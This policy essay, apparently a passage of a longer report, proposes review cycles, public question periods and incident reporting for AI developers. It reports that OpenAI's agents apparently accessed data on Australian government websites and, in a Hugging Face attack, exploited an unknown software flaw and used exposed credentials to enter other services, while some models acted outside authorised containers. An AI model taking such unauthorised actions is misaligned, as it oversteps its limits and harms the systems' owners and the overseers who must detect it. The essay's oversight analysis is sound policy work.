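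Suppose OpenAI had been subject only to a reporting cycle like the Paris Agreement's. Emissions figures can be up to two years old when a country reports them, so a breach in June 2026 might first appear in the report due at the end of December 2028. If the review took as long as the EU's first one, the findings would come out in September 2029, more than three years after the breach. By then OpenAI would probably have retired the model, and anyone else could have used the same weakness in the portal.

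A duty to report incidents promptly would have worked much better, though it would have shortened only part of the delay. If New York's 72-hour limit had applied to this breach from the day OpenAI discovered it, the company would have had to report it by 3 September at the latest. Under California's usual 15-day limit, the email of 10 September might have been on time, depending on when in August the company found out. Reports under both laws go to an American state, so Australia would need its own rule or a promise that the state would pass the information on. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this.

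Between June and August, OpenAI didn't know what its model had done, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that period. Australia also can't rely on its own agencies to notice such breaches, since Kwon agreed that this one might never have come to light without the company's email. Periodic review could help by checking how well a developer looks for incidents. A common table could show when each incident happened, when the company discovered it and when it told those affected. A reviewer could compare the gaps between these dates from one period to the next and search a sample of records for incidents missing from the table.

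That review would have to happen far more often than every two years. METR's finding about Anthropic's July models came out on 5 November, 113 days later. Even a fast review may therefore describe models that the company has already replaced.

But a company's habits change more slowly than its models. OpenAI told the inquiry that it now notifies affected parties immediately, and that it is checking its agents' activity back to November 2025. It has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents acted in unintended ways. A reviewer in mid-2027 could ask for the dates of every later incident, contact some of the organisations involved and find out how quickly OpenAI had notified them.

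## Could AI developers be questioned in public, and what if one refuses?

An expert reviewer questions a developer in private. In the Paris system, governments then ask their own questions in public through the FMCP. AI developers face no regular session like this, but legislators in Australia and the United States questioned several of them in 2026, which gives some idea of how an FMCP for developers would go.

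### What the Sydney hearing produced

OpenAI and Anthropic gave evidence to an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October 2026. By then, Information Age reported, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government websites.

The committee got some specific answers. When a member asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers about the Medicare breach, OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that staff had seen it as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He added that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, which had let it warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, much sooner than with Medicare.

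Other answers were less useful. Kwon said the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to alignment had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". That might mean 10% or 20%, and the reports of the hearing give no earlier figure to compare it with. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, but the committee could not check that by asking more questions.

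Sam Altman declined to appear, as The Straits Times reported. Kwon is senior, but Altman would have drawn more coverage.

Six days after the hearing, the committee advised the prime minister to put independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November the government announced plans to require frontier developers operating in Australia to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly. A new regulator would enforce both duties. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the government described these measures as aligned with the committee's early advice.

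The hearing was not solely responsible, since the breach had already caused an uproar and the government was considering mandatory reporting anyway. But a parliamentary committee that gets a poor answer can recommend a law, while a delegate in the FMCP can only ask again.

### Rules for a question period

A question period for developers could combine the FMCP's timetable with the follow-up of a parliamentary inquiry. One possible version has five steps:

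1. After a developer publishes its yearly tables and reviewers publish their findings, a secretariat accepts written questions for a month. Each must concern a commitment, a table entry or an incident.
2. The developer has a month to reply. It may withhold an answer from the public if it gives a reason, such as security or a trade secret, and shows the information to a cleared reviewer.
3. The secretariat publishes the questions and answers side by side and marks each question as answered, withheld or ignored. A questioner who thinks the reply misses the point can add a short note.
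4. A senior executive takes questions in an open session, starting with those the company ignored.
5. Anything still unanswered goes on next year's list.

Publishing the answers is easy, and the British Parliament's Treasury Committee (2025) has already published written responses from AI providers. The marking in step 3 matters more, because a long, polite reply can hide a skipped question.

An exchange with the US Congress shows how these rules might work. On 10 August 2026, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, led dozens of members in writing to OpenAI and Anthropic about their security incidents. Both companies replied. Casar called the replies insufficient and published them online with his objections in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The middle column below gives his side of the dispute,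 and the last column applies the rules above.

| Request | Result, according to Casar | Under the rules above |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of the incidents (both companies) | Not released | Withheld; a cleared reviewer reads them |
| How often in the past year a model in internal use acted outside its authorised container (Anthropic) | Not addressed | A published number |
| Whether the company told a government, those affected or the public (Anthropic) | Not addressed | Yes or no for each event, with a date |
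| Which internal systems a compromised model could reach (Anthropic) | Not addressed | Withheld; a cleared reviewer checks |

Companies have good reasons to keep raw logs private. According to MLex's *US Congress calls on OpenAI to explain AI security incident* (2026), OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw in the Hugging Face attack and used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services. A published log could show the next attacker how to repeat the attack. A count of incidents would reveal much less, so withholding the count would be harder to justify.

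OpenAI gave new information in its reply. It said it had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests and was developing automated shutdown (The Indian Express, *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* that, for now, staff who receive an alert pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A questioner could ask a year later how many times staff had paused an activity.

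The questions should come after expert review because reviewers find things worth asking about. When Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions in September, he relied on METR's investigation of the attack. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* notes that METR had mainly examined the week from 7 to 13 July and did not establish when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing. Hawley pointed out that the investigators could not query the internal model involved in 95% of the attack activity. He complained that OpenAI had redacted important details about that model, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

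### Who should ask

If the AI version kept the FMCP's rule that only governments may ask questions, the most important questioner would be the US government, which might not want to embarrass American companies in front of China.

American legislators from both parties have been much less reluctant, but diplomats usually speak for the executive branch. The two branches can disagree sharply, as they did in November over the chip maker Nvidia, a Seoul signatory. According to the tracker in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), members of both parties demanded answers after President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. House committees arranged a transcribed interview with Huang, and the senior Democrat on one of them argued that this was no substitute for a public hearing.

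Parliamentary committees should therefore be able to submit questions directly, but some now go through ministers. In September the UK's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised the Hugging Face attack with the AI minister in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

Researchers should be able to ask questions too, because few governments have staff who could spot a weak evaluation. Employees may know best what to ask, but they risk their jobs by asking. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats urged Altman in October to protect whistleblowers. The secretariat could accept anonymous questions from employees and ask them in its own name.

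Rival developers are the least suitable questioners. They would have the expertise to ask hard questions, but they would also have reason to make a competitor look bad or to avoid subjects on which they were vulnerable themselves. In Sydney, Orr said Anthropic would have told the government of a breach "within a matter of days or sooner", which The Straits Times took as a dig at OpenAI.

### Where to hold it

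| Forum | Who gives it a mandate | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next AI summit | The host and participating governments | It is where developers made the promises | Each host can change the agenda |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN General Assembly | Every government can attend | Short and very crowded |
| OECD meeting | The G7, for the Hiroshima framework | The OECD already collects companies' answers every year | China is not a member |
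| National parliament | National law | It can follow up with legislation | Foreign executives can stay away |

The UN's Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew representatives of 170 countries and more than 4,000 participants (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). The second session is due in New York in May 2027, and the mandate is to give governments and others a platform for discussion (Wang and Chen, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, Xinhua). The mandate leaves room for questions but does not oblige companies to answer them.

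Time would also be short. If the Dialogue gave each group of five companies 90 minutes, as the FMCP does for countries, questioning the 20 Seoul signatories would take six hours, most of one day of the two-day meeting. Governments might not want to spend the time that way. In written submissions before the first session, they were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others chose safety, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

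Creating the session would probably need broad agreement as well. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the General Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, called agreement among the UN's 193 members "almost impossible". She also argued that groups of willing countries needn't wait for everyone else.

The OECD looks like the best place to start, at least for written questions. It already has a questionnaire, a yearly cycle and a website where it could post the replies. But companies objected to being ranked, and they may object to a list of ignored questions for the same reason. Chinese developers would also need a way to take part, perhaps through an open session at the UN or an AI summit.

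### Competition law and trade secrets

Competition law generally bars rivals from coordinating on prices, output or business plans, and questions about safety can come close to such coordination. For example, one of the promises to delay in Anthropic's current framework depends on whether its rivals have strong safeguards. If OpenAI asked whether its safeguards counted, and Anthropic replied that it would wait for OpenAI's next release before deciding, the two companies would be discussing when to bring out competing products.

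Holding the session in public doesn't stop companies from signaling their intentions to each other. A simpler precaution is to restrict questions to what has already happened, such as test results, incidents and missed deadlines. Governments could still ask about future plans in private. Keeping rivals off the list of questioners would also help.

Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle than they appear. A company can say whether and when it told Australia about a breach without revealing how it trains its models. But companies might use the trade-secret exemption to withhold embarrassing facts. A reviewer who sees the withheld answer could report that the company's reason doesn't justify withholding it, without revealing the answer.

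### When a company doesn't take part

Six of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments still had no safety framework ten months after the deadline, and the text has no procedure for asking them why.

The Hiroshima framework has a similar gap, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were not on the list of pledges when its new form opened. The OECD's sanction is removal from its website, which has no effect on companies that aren't listed there.

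Publishing the names of non-reporters is the easiest response, and it may have worked once. NVIDIA produced a safety framework after METR listed it as having none, though nobody has established that the list was the reason. The Midas Project publicly criticised Mistral AI in February 2025, but the company still had no framework that December. The Paris compliance committee had more success when it considered naming silent countries. It had also written to them repeatedly, and a secretariat for AI could at least write to developers in the same way.

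Governments have more influence over companies that want something from them. They could refuse to buy AI services from a developer that doesn't report. The Australian committee proposed letting companies train models in Australia only if they gave security agencies early access to the models. Neither condition would affect a developer that didn't want government contracts or to train models in Australia. Australia also wants investment from these companies, which makes it harder to turn them away.

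Investors could ask for the same reports, since a bank or pension fund may worry about lawsuits after an AI agent breaks into someone's systems. But investors also profit when a company releases its models sooner, so relying on them would be unwise.

Legal duties bind companies that would rather not take part. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, as Constantin notes. California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Democrats gain subpoena power in both houses of Congress on 3 January 2027 and will then be able to demand the logs that Casar, a Democrat, could only request.

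These powers are too new to have much of a record. There is indirect evidence from the climate system, where countries that had to report were more likely to eventually submit overdue reports than countries that could choose whether to report. But the second group was also poorer, which may explain some of the difference.

### Would pressure drive companies out?

The argument against pressuring developers is that a company can leave a voluntary scheme without legal penalty, and would do so if every session brought it bad press. The companies with the most to hide would leave first. On this view, a polite session that every developer attends is better than a tough one that some refuse to attend.

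If only the companies that report incidents have to answer questions, reporting puts them at a disadvantage. Casar wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic because people knew about their incidents. A developer that had not looked for incidents, or had kept quiet about them, would not have received a letter.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Sydney hearing that they would welcome mandatory incident reporting. That was easy for OpenAI to say while apologising, and neither company had seen the details of a law. Still, they have a commercial reason to mean it, because a legal duty would also apply to their rivals. A threat to leave the country rather than answer questions is also less credible, because the company would have to give up all its customers there.

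The Australian committee's final report suggests requiring companies to report potential unauthorised activity by their systems, while barring regulators from using that information to penalise them. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties for what they found, according to Piper Alderman. Companies would risk less by reporting honestly, but the rule would do little about a company that stays silent, unless someone else can discover what its agents have done.
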